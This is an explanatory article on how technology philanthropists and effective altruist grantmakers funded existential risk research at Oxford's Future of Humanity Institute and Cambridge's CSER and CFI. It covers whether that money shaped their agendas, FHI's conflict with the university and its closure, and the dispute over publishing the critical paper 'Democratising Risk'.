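# Donor influence on existential risk research at Oxford and Cambridge

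## Who paid for the three centres, and how much?

Existential risk research is the academic study of events that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy most of humanity's future potential. In Britain it developed mainly in three university centres: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge also leads. Much of their money came from people who had made fortunes in technology and from grantmakers close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. People have disputed whether those donors steered the young field or discouraged dissent within it.

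### The centres and their funders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and brought philosophers together with mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. The fullest public account of its finances is in a final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Sandberg, a long-serving FHI researcher, warns that the report is neither unbiased nor complete.

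Three people founded CSER in 2012: the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. CFI opened in 2016 to study the long-term opportunities and challenges of artificial intelligence (AI), a subject that partly overlaps with existential risk.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest of the effective altruist funders. It spends mainly the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, ran a grant competition in 2015, funded mostly by Elon Musk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes mainly Tallinn's money. According to SFF, it started in 2019 with about $2m from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received the money from Tallinn.

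Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI and was the main donor behind SFF, so a grant to CSER from FLI or SFF, both American, came from an organisation in which one of CSER's founders had a large part.

Other funders had no particular tie to effective altruism. They included the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school within Oxford; the European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research with European Union money; the Templeton World Charity Foundation, founded by the investor John Templeton; and the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity funded by the fortune of the soap manufacturer William Lever.

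### How a donor can influence research

A donor can tell researchers what to study, what to conclude or what to leave unpublished. A donor can also fund some people and topics and leave the rest to find money elsewhere. Grantees do not have to change their opinions, but after some years the field contains more of the people and subjects that the donor favoured. Researchers may also censor themselves by holding back work they expect a funder to dislike, whether or not the funder would.

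A donor's instructions may survive in a contract or an email, and a donor's choices show up in grant records and staff lists. Self-censorship leaves little evidence except what researchers later say about their own motives, and a funder may cause it without ever threatening anyone.

The form of a gift also matters. Recipients may spend an unrestricted grant as they choose but must spend an earmarked grant on a stated post or project. Core funding, which covers a centre's running costs and permanent work, makes the centre more dependent on the donor than a project grant of the same size, because the centre itself is at risk if the money stops.

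### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was short of money for its first decade. In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Sandberg records that the Martin School, then called the James Martin 21st Century School, gave it £1.3m between 2006 and 2012. The school's programme on future technology gave another £1.2m for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000 to that. From 2013 to 2016 the insurer Amlin paid £0.9m for joint work on systemic risk. Insurers relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe, and Amlin wanted to know whether a common error could hurt the whole industry. Other private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

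Sandberg attributes 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. The sums above total about £4.4m and give similar shares, with 57% from the Martin School, 21% from Amlin and 22% from private donors, if the £225,000 counts among the private gifts.

But the match depends on leaving out three other awards listed in the same final report. The European Union paid for FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. In 2015 the ERC awarded Bostrom €2m for work on decisions about speculative but potentially catastrophic threats (Oxford Martin School, *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats*, 2015). The same year FHI researchers won $1.8m from FLI. At 2015 exchange rates the ERC and FLI awards are worth about £2.6m together, and counting them in full would reduce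 the Martin School's share to a little over a third. Sandberg's split may omit them because most of the money was for work after 2016, but that cannot explain why it also omits ENHANCE.

The "Martin School" money was largely technology philanthropy in origin. James Martin, who endowed the school, was an information technology entrepreneur and author. Sandberg credits him personally with FHI's initial funding and says that he "took a special interest in FHI's research". The second round came from the school. Formally this is university funding, so the split between "university" and "donor" money in these years depends on how far back one traces it. Wealthy technologists were paying for FHI well before effective altruism had any large grantmakers.

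After a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Musk pledged $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI's call for proposals drew nearly 300 applicants, and its *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winning teams, who were to share about $7m. The largest grant, $1.5m, went to Bostrom for a "Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence", a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for technical and policy research. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the grant at £1m and lists FHI and CSER as the recipients, but does not specify how they would divide it.

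Open Philanthropy also contributed to that round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), a write-up from the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, gives its share as $1,186,000, alongside $6m from Musk. The write-up also discloses personal ties. Daniel Dewey, an FHI research fellow, helped to administer the competition, and five applicants had present or past links with FHI. Nick Beckstead, who took part in Open Philanthropy's decision, was a former FHI employee and still a research associate there. A review panel made the final allocations. The disclosure shows that people at Open Philanthropy and FHI belonged to the same small circle before the large grants began, though it is not evidence that anyone acted improperly. Beckstead later investigated the two largest general awards that Open Philanthropy made to FHI.

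Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) to FHI. At that point FHI took in and spent about £1m a year, and most of its income still came from academic grants. Its other funders were FLI, the ERC, the Leverhulme Trust and several individuals. FHI planned to add £1m of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327m, and to hire junior staff with the rest. Academic grants came irregularly, so holding more than a year's costs in reserve would let FHI offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) describes a smaller grant of $115,652, recommended in 2016, to support hiring one named researcher, Piers Millett.

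In July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*. That is about £4.5m a year, more than four times FHI's annual budget in early 2017, and three times the total of Sandberg's itemised list for the first eleven years. Sandberg says the donation behind the awards was the largest Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

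Open Philanthropy committed less than the maximum grant and made part of the package conditional on successful hiring. A large part of the award went unspent. Open Philanthropy's published figure of $12,250,810 (about £9.3m at mid-2018 exchange rates) covers only the sum committed, which was 70% of the maximum. Sandberg's figure of £13.3m is close to the maximum, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

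Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* records a further $939,263 for doctoral posts in February 2020, and its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* records $1,586,224 that May for a scheme that gave young researchers two years at the institute. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes. Another $400,000, for administration, went through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation UK; Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates this grant to November 2021. Including $30,000 for a survey of economists, the eight grants that Open Philanthropy lists for FHI total $20,439,235, three fifths of which came from the 2018 package.

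Tallinn's fund gave FHI much less than Open Philanthropy did. In late 2020 FHI's Research Scholars Programme received $218,000 from SFF and $30,000 from Tallinn himself, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The total of $248,000 is little more than 1% of what Open Philanthropy committed. Another $765,000 went through BERI in 2021, with $495,000 for BERI's collaboration with FHI and $270,000 for FHI's centre on AI governance. Tallinn supplied all but $34,000 of this, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb supplied the rest. Including the money sent through BERI, the SFF grant rounds brought FHI about a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's commitment.

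### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

CSER announced its existence before it had premises or long-term funding. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a 2013 post by its acting manager, says that Tallinn's seed donation paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach, and staff time for grant applications and fundraising. The donation also bought out part of the manager's time from his existing employer, FHI at Oxford, and so allowed FHI to hire part-time help.

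The founders planned to fund the research itself with public money. In January 2013 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Humanity Institute applied to the European Research Council for a five-year project, "A New Science of Existential Risk", with Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta as joint leaders. The application passed two rounds and failed in the last. When CSER reported this, it also announced two new sponsors who would add to Tallinn's gift. Matt Wage worked in finance and was a member of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in young companies. Their money would cover events, grant-writing, networking and publicity for a year. CSER did not say how much either of them or Tallinn gave.

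Private donors kept the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's small office going for about three years while it looked for research money. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, wrote of the centre in April 2015 that it "isn't really there, at least not as a physical place". The centre's first postdoctoral researchers started that September, according to its *About us* page.

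A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation turned CSER into a research centre. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists $2,744,668 for October 2015 to September 2018, for a project directed by Price to develop and test a general method for studying and managing such risks. CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks* calls this the centre's flagship project. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a successor project under Rees, which received $1,606,435 for December 2019 to November 2022. It covered forecasting, policy proposals and links with people who manage risks in government and industry. The two grants total $4,351,103.

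On paper they leave a gap of fourteen months, and other funders were paying by then. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* lists £668,145 over five years towards CSER salaries. The trust supports research at Cambridge and usually requires a department to find matching money, most often from outside the university, so a local academic grant like this can increase a centre's need for donors.

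The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave CSER $40,000 and then $50,000 in 2019, and Tallinn gave $145,000 through SFF in 2021. *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) also lists $20,000 from Tallinn that the fund's main table omits. These grants total $255,000, which is consistent with the EA Forum's page on CSER, which put SFF's support at over $200,000 in June 2022. BERI received another $57,000 for its collaboration with the centre. The direct grants were all for general support, so CSER could decide how to use them.

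Tallinn gave to these recipients through SFF, which asks a panel of recommenders to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant and bases the amounts on those estimates. However, the funders decide how much weight each recommender gets, and they can adjust the result or give outside the process. Tallinn was a founder of CSER, but in the round that brought it $145,000, Tallinn gave $1m to another Cambridge recipient, the research group of David Krueger, who works on machine learning.

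Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, listed no grant to CSER in its grants database in December 2021, although some of its money may have reached the centre through the joint FLI award of 2015. The lack of a direct grant is the sharpest financial difference between CSER and FHI.

The Templeton, Isaac Newton Trust and SFF grants, with the BERI money, come to roughly $5.6m, of which Tallinn's side supplied about 6%. Technology and effective altruist donors would account for about a quarter if CSER had received the whole of the joint FLI award, which it did not. The seed gifts would raise both figures by an unknown amount, and the published grants are not complete accounts. Still, most of CSER's known research income up to 2022 came from donors other than Tallinn, although it owed its existence to him. FLI became much more important to CSER later, when it funded a new director's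 post from 2023.

### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CFI began with the kind of funding that CSER had failed to get. In December 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced a ten-year grant of just over $15m, or £10m, from the Leverhulme Trust. That is £1m a year from one source, about as much as FHI's entire budget in early 2017. The grant was also much longer than FHI's 2018 award, which was for three years.

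The centres' staff overlapped more than their funding did. The proposal for CFI originated at CSER, and Price led the new centre with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. Bostrom headed its Oxford branch, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. Part of the Leverhulme money evidently reached FHI, since Open Philanthropy counted the trust among FHI's funders in 2017. Tallinn, Wage and Elenowitz had paid for grant-writing at CSER, so their small gifts may well have helped to win CFI's large grant.

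There is little sign of effective altruist money in CFI itself. SFF made no grants to it in any round from 2019 to the first half of 2022. Individual projects could still raise their own funds, including from technology donors, so the Leverhulme grant may not have been CFI's only income. But its core funding came from Leverhulme, a general research charity with no stake in the field.

The table lists the main awards up to autumn 2022. Shares of budget are available only for FHI's first decade, and they are based on Sandberg's incomplete count.

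| Centre | Funder | Amount | Years | Purpose | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School | £2.5m | 2006–2014 | Initial funding; future technology | 60% (2005–2016) |
| FHI | Amlin | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance | 20% (2005–2016) |
| FHI | Private donors | About £1m | Before 2016 | Donations | 20% (2005–2016) |
| FHI | European Research Council | €2m | From 2015 | Decisions about catastrophic threats | – |
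| FHI | Open Philanthropy | $20.4m | From 2016 | Reserves, research posts, training, administration | – |
| FHI | SFF and Tallinn | $248,000 | 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | – |
| FHI and CSER | FLI (Musk and Open Philanthropy) | $1.5m | From 2015 | Joint AI policy centre | – |
| CSER | Tallinn, Wage, Elenowitz | Not stated | From 2013 | Setting up, events, fundraising | – |
| CSER | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $4.35m | 2015–2022 | Two research projects | – |
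| CSER | Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | Five years, awarded 2018 | Salaries | – |
| CSER | SFF and Tallinn | $255,000 | 2019–2021 | General support | – |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Ten years, awarded 2015 | Core funding | – |

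## Did the money change what the centres studied and how they were run?

### FHI's turn to artificial intelligence

Donors had the best opportunity to set the agenda at FHI, where Open Philanthropy became the largest funder. FHI had turned to AI years before Open Philanthropy first funded it, though AI was one of Open Philanthropy's main concerns and dominated FHI's later work.

In its first years FHI mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. Bostrom was already interested in AI and had written a paper in 1997 on when computers might be powerful enough to match the human brain, but AI was only one of several subjects at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. Sandberg writes that the shift towards AI began in 2009, when Bostrom started a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. It became *Superintelligence*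 (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of AI far more capable than people. FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and circulated an early manuscript there. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Work on enhancement was winding down by then, because FHI's staff expected it to matter less than AI and catastrophic risks.

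Open Philanthropy made its first grant to FHI in 2016, and that grant was for biosecurity.

Other technology donors were involved earlier. In January 2012, Sandberg forwarded an advertisement for the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on machine superintelligence to a mailing list (Sandberg 2012, *Oxford*). The three-year post was named after a technology investor and donor. Dewey, one of FHI's first two AI safety researchers, held it, according to the author details of an article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. The fellowship belonged to the Martin School's programme on future technology, which also received money from an unnamed donor, possibly Tamas. FHI later had an AI safety initiative named after him too.

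Tallinn was also funding AI work by then, though not necessarily at Oxford. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, counted him among the ten largest donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence from 2010. The institute, an American group, studied the dangers of advanced AI. He visited FHI occasionally, but it is unclear whether he gave it money in those years, since Sandberg does not name the individuals who donated before 2016.

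These dates rule out Open Philanthropy as the cause of FHI's turn to AI and make Tamas an unlikely one. Bostrom had been working on the book for more than two years when FHI advertised the fellowship. Private money helped turn one philosopher's project into a group with its own staff, but the Martin School played a larger part because it paid for most of the programme that housed the fellowship.

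The researchers also seem to have influenced the donors. The University of Oxford presented the 2015 grant funded by Musk as following the success of *Superintelligence*, which Musk had endorsed. In a 2021 case study for the REF, the national assessment of university research, Oxford credited FHI's work with "the introduction of AI safety as a focus area for philanthropic funding". Universities write these case studies to win credit for their influence, so Oxford had a reason to put the claim strongly. But the large grants for AI did come after the book, which supports the claim.

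The Leverhulme Trust, a general research charity, also helped pay for the expansion, and so encouraged the same change of subject as technology donors did. When it announced its grant for CFI, Bostrom expected the money to let FHI "significantly further scale up our own research", according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*.

### Academic grants and unrestricted money

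People who worked at FHI tend to say that academic funding distorted their research until philanthropy freed them from it. Sandberg writes that in the early years they sometimes took on less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". They also felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal scholarship. The pressure affected appointments too, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on the panels.

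Sandberg quotes an online commenter who said FHI's output was scattered because it lacked unrestricted money and its staff had to "chase academic funding pots". The commenter feared that private donors would see the less relevant work and decide not to give. The comment was therefore partly an appeal for funds, but it shows that the complaint predates FHI's closure.

Any kind of sponsor could pull FHI away from its main interests by paying for a specified project, and academic funders did so more often than other sponsors. For ENHANCE, the European project on human enhancement, FHI's staff produced what the contract required while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about. The insurance work for Amlin, a private company, produced a scoring system for systemic risk in 2015, but Sandberg says that it "was not a natural fit", and FHI later handed the research to a collaboration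 with another Oxford institute.

Sandberg credits Open Philanthropy's "generous and unrestricted funding" with letting FHI expand as its researchers thought best. Staff could form their own groups and run them largely as they chose. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak.

"Unrestricted" describes the 2017 general support grant better than the much larger 2018 award. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes £6m committed at the start, with further money earmarked for recruiting staff. Sandberg also calls the foundation "aligned with FHI's mission", which limits what his testimony can prove. Researchers who share a donor's aims may feel completely free, but their experience does not show what would have happened if they had wanted to spend several years on something the donor thought unimportant.

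### What Open Philanthropy chose to support

Open Philanthropy could still have shaped research through its choice of whom to fund. According to its account of the 2017 grant, Beckstead thought FHI's researchers had impressive breadth, philosophical sophistication and "values aligned with effective altruism". The grant was also relevant to Open Philanthropy's interest in "growing and empowering the effective altruism community". So agreement with the movement's values counted in FHI's favour, alongside academic merit.

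Open Philanthropy had other reasons for the grant, which probably mattered more. Beckstead considered *Superintelligence* the best strategic analysis so far of risks from advanced AI, and hoped above all that the grant would increase Bostrom's output. Open Philanthropy also valued FHI's technical collaboration with the AI company Google DeepMind, and knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI.

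It had several reservations about FHI. It thought junior researchers got too little attention from a senior supervisor and that FHI had little experience of policy analysis and advocacy. Much of FHI's most influential work came from Bostrom, whose own research was already funded, so extra money might achieve much less than the first sums had. It also worried that FHI's limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology might make FHI's work on those subjects less credible or cause FHI to miss important points.

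The grants addressed several of these weaknesses. In 2016 Open Philanthropy helped FHI hire Piers Millett because it saw expertise in biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as a key staffing need. The general support grant helped pay for the Governance of AI Program, which Allan Dafoe joined FHI to establish in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, the largest parts of the 2018 award went to a training programme led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, to biosecurity research and to AI governance. The award also covered macrostrategy, FHI's term for research into how present actions affect humanity's long-term future.

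Biosecurity is the clearest sign that the money affected what FHI studied. Before 2016 FHI had covered biological threats mostly as one catastrophe among many. A donor then identified a gap and paid for Millett to fill it. After Millett's appointment FHI built a dedicated team, which took part in meetings on the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2019 Millett co-wrote a paper on the danger of spreading hazardous knowledge about biotechnology, and during the pandemic the team worked on forecasting and on measures against the virus. The donor later put much larger sums into biosecurity.

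But FHI's staff had their own reasons for these choices. Sandberg says they came to see AI governance as necessary because a technical solution to AI safety would achieve little if developers did not adopt it. They started the training programme because applicants for research posts were often too narrowly focused. Since FHI wanted the same things as Open Philanthropy, the grants do not show whose idea came first, but Open Philanthropy did decide which of FHI's plans could grow fastest.

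FHI's training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, could have had the most lasting effect. FHI also gave doctoral scholarships to students whose research fitted its core subjects. It hired people on short contracts and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered perhaps 30% of them an extension. FHI chose the people in each case, but Open Philanthropy was paying an institute whose values it shared to select and train the field's next generation.

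Open Philanthropy's published questions for reviewing the 2017 grant leave room for independence, because none concern the conclusions that researchers reached. Its staff planned to ask whom FHI had hired, what those people and Millett had produced, how useful the reserves had been and whether FHI had won other grants, and to ask about the collaborations with AI companies.

FLI's 2015 competition also worked by selection. The researchers wrote the plan for the joint Oxford-Cambridge centre themselves, and FLI chose it. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the plan, which focused explicitly on the long-term effects of AI.

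Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar and co-author of the disputed paper "Democratising Risk", thinks much of the institute's work was poor. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough 2025), a chapter of a book on people who try to prevent catastrophes, reports Cremer's objection to dividing existential risk into separate threats such as AI, pandemics and climate change. Cremer thinks researchers should study the institutions and pressures that raise the overall level of risk. Open Philanthropy's programmes divide risk in the same way, so its grants may have entrenched the division. They did not create it, since Bostrom's 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* already treated asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology as separate subjects. FHI's usual answer is that a small institute would be unlikely to get quick results by studying underlying causes.

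### Comparing the three centres

The Cambridge centres had different funders and different subjects. CSER worked on climate change and volcanic eruptions as well as AI, while CFI studied AI and society more widely. FHI, which had the most effective altruist money, concentrated on AI, biosecurity and the far future. This appears at first to support the claim that the money narrowed FHI's agenda.

CFI was the only one of the three centres devoted entirely to AI, yet its core funding came from a general research charity, so an interest in AI is poor evidence of influence by technology donors. The centres differed more in the questions they asked about AI than in their interest in it. CFI's programme included subjects such as autonomous weapons and drones, according to the Future of Life Institute. Cambridge's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities helped to put the proposal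 together. FHI was a small philosophical institute when it became interested in superintelligent machines, and its director had studied AI, physics and computational neuroscience.

CSER's breadth may partly reflect the backgrounds of its founders, who included an astronomer and a philosopher. Its main early grant, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, paid for general methods of managing extreme risks from technology, which could have encouraged CSER to study different threats. If so, a funder influenced CSER too. But a grant for technological risks does not obviously explain research on volcanoes, so the interests of CSER's staff probably mattered as well.

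Comparing the three centres cannot isolate the effect of the money, because they differed in founders, staff, disciplines and funders, and were also connected to one another. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was FHI's administrator before he became CSER's founding executive director, and FHI and CSER shared the FLI award.

Changes within FHI are better evidence, because Bostrom directed it throughout. Its work on biosecurity, AI governance and training grew after Open Philanthropy's money arrived. Research on other subjects continued without any obvious interest from donors. In 2018 and 2021, FHI's researchers published work on why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations, and Sandberg expanded a programme on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. Such work could count as macrostrategy, but Open Philanthropy did not mention it when describing its two largest general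 awards. The money seems to have added large new areas to FHI's research while leaving Bostrom and his staff room to pursue their older interests.

### The limits of donor power at Oxford

Open Philanthropy could pay for posts at FHI, but the Faculty of Philosophy controlled hiring. This became a serious problem with the 2018 award, because part of the money depended on successful hiring and the faculty had little administrative capacity to hire for an institute that had grown larger than the faculty itself. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising. Much of the award remained unspent, which Sandberg attributes to the limited capacity and the freeze.

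The most detailed account of the conflict is the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy funds *Asterisk*. Ough's book chapter repeats much of the article, so it is not independent confirmation. He relied heavily on former FHI staff, because the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement. But he also reported criticism of FHI from people who had worked there.

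All the former staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty meant the freeze and other measures to throttle their work. Their complaints about procedure were older. One administrator exchanged 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to extend the COVID-19 forecasting project he had led at FHI to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have spent it on outside software engineers, and the expansion did not happen. Kulveit made a milder charge than deliberate obstruction. He blamed the mismatch between the speed of the crisis and the speed at which universities process grants.

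At FHI's request, Open Philanthropy, the institute's largest donor, then asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. The request failed, and FHI staff told Ough that it was badly received. This is the clearest reported case of a donor intervening in how one of the centres was run, and the donor was acting for the researchers against their own university.

The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Oxford's power to block the spending of a donor's money inside the university did not stop the researchers from leaving. By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

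FHI's critics, including some former colleagues, put much of the blame on its own management. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The faculty criticised staff for travelling without risk assessments and for using Gmail instead of the university's email system. In his August 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research before relations with Oxford. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but said that once it reached the faculty, it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford.

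The two explanations are compatible, and philanthropic money probably made both problems worse. It let FHI grow quickly inside a slow administration and reduced its need to meet ordinary academic standards. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An institute funded by academic grants would have had to give more weight to such papers.

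Hostility to effective altruism is a weaker explanation. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected that Oxford held a grudge against the movement. But the Global Priorities Institute, which employed the movement's co-founder William MacAskill, belonged to the same faculty as FHI and outlasted it. Ough describes the institute as easier for other academics to understand than FHI.

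In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him, investigated and concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. The episode damaged FHI's reputation, but FHI's conflict with Oxford had begun earlier. A commenter in *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion of the closure, reported being consulted before the controversy for a review of FHI's position at Oxford, and said relations were already "highly dysfunctional" then. Another participant sympathised with Oxford because some of FHI's policy work looked more like activism than research. A third replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations.

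FHI's senior staff considered leaving the university, joining one of its colleges or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but none of these plans succeeded. In late 2023 the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, Oxford said it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute and the email had played no part. In its public statement, the university acknowledged FHI's contribution to the field and otherwise said only that it regularly reviews its research structures. Within four months Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely different staff.

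## Could researchers criticise ideas their funders favoured?

Open Philanthropy chose FHI partly because it shared the institute's values, so its steady support is poor evidence of how it would treat researchers who rejected them. The best documented test came in December 2021, when Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published a critique of the ideas that Bostrom and others had built the field on.

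Cremer was herself part of that field. In 2017, the German magazine *Stern* introduced its readers to effective altruism through a profile of her at 22, according to *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article about the movement. She later spent time at all three centres, as a research scholar at FHI, an affiliated researcher at CSER and a visitor at CFI.

### The techno-utopian approach

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) used the term "techno-utopian approach" for a set of beliefs that they thought had shaped existential risk research from the start. People who hold these beliefs think a future with the most advanced possible technology could contain enormous value, mostly in lives better than present human ones. They think failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so everyone has an overwhelming duty to prevent such a failure,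 if necessary by exceptional measures.

The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in ways of living beyond present human biology, such as far longer lives or digital minds. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, and a new happy life adds to that sum wherever and whenever someone lives it. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists argue that, in some situations, people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the long-run future.

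These positions reinforce one another through expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth. If so, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save an expected ten billion lives, more than the present population of the world. The calculation assumes that possible future lives count as much as present ones and that someone can estimate such a small change in risk. Cremer and Kemp suspected that many people would reject the first assumption, and thought researchers had no rigorous way to make the estimate.

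They also objected to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which counts both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress as existential catastrophes. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They complained that the field rarely considered stopping a dangerous technology and preferred to develop protective technologies first.

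Cremer and Kemp based their claim that this approach dominated the field on definitions, citation counts and popular books. Most researchers still used Bostrom's definitions or close variants. In May 2021, two of his papers had a total of 1,046 citations, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp called this comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers came out in 2002 and 2013 and the alternative only in 2018. The books are better evidence, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, brought versions of these ideas to a large public. Cremer and Kemp accepted that not every publication in this tradition endorsed all of it.

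### What the paper established about donors

Most of the paper's evidence about donors is in one footnote. Cremer and Kemp list Musk's gift to FLI, Tallinn's part in founding CSER, Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI and a $25m FLI programme backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin. They also used Open Philanthropy's database to add up $196m for risks from AI, $99m for biosecurity and $37m for global catastrophic risks, noting that some of the AI money had nothing to do with existential risk. The figures show that a few very rich people paid for much of the field, but not that any donor changed a conclusion or refused money to a critic.

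The link between the donors and the techno-utopian approach is an inference. Cremer and Kemp wrote that the worldview "appears to resonate with key funders", citing as their example a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. They also thought it resembled an optimism about technology common in Silicon Valley. But donors and researchers could share a view because the researchers persuaded the donors, as FHI seems to have done with AI. The resemblance is not obviously due to self-interest either. When other critics later made a similar argument, a commenter replied that many effective altruists wanted to slow AI down, which would hurt anyone who had invested in it.

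### The dispute over publication

Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes how the paper came to be published. According to Cremer, the published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed drafts, and the authors had approached about half of them because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer wrote that many effective altruists judged the paper on its arguments and improved it, while others accused the pair of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Cremer also wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors.

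Cremer's most serious allegation was that some reviewers tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. These reviewers, often senior scholars, told the authors in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. She added, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

Cremer recalled in a later Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), that some people thought the authors' institutions "might vanish". That fear was easier to understand at FHI, where Open Philanthropy was the largest funder, than at CSER, which got most of its known income from other sources. But CSER received general support from Tallinn's fund, so its staff could have worried about that donor instead.

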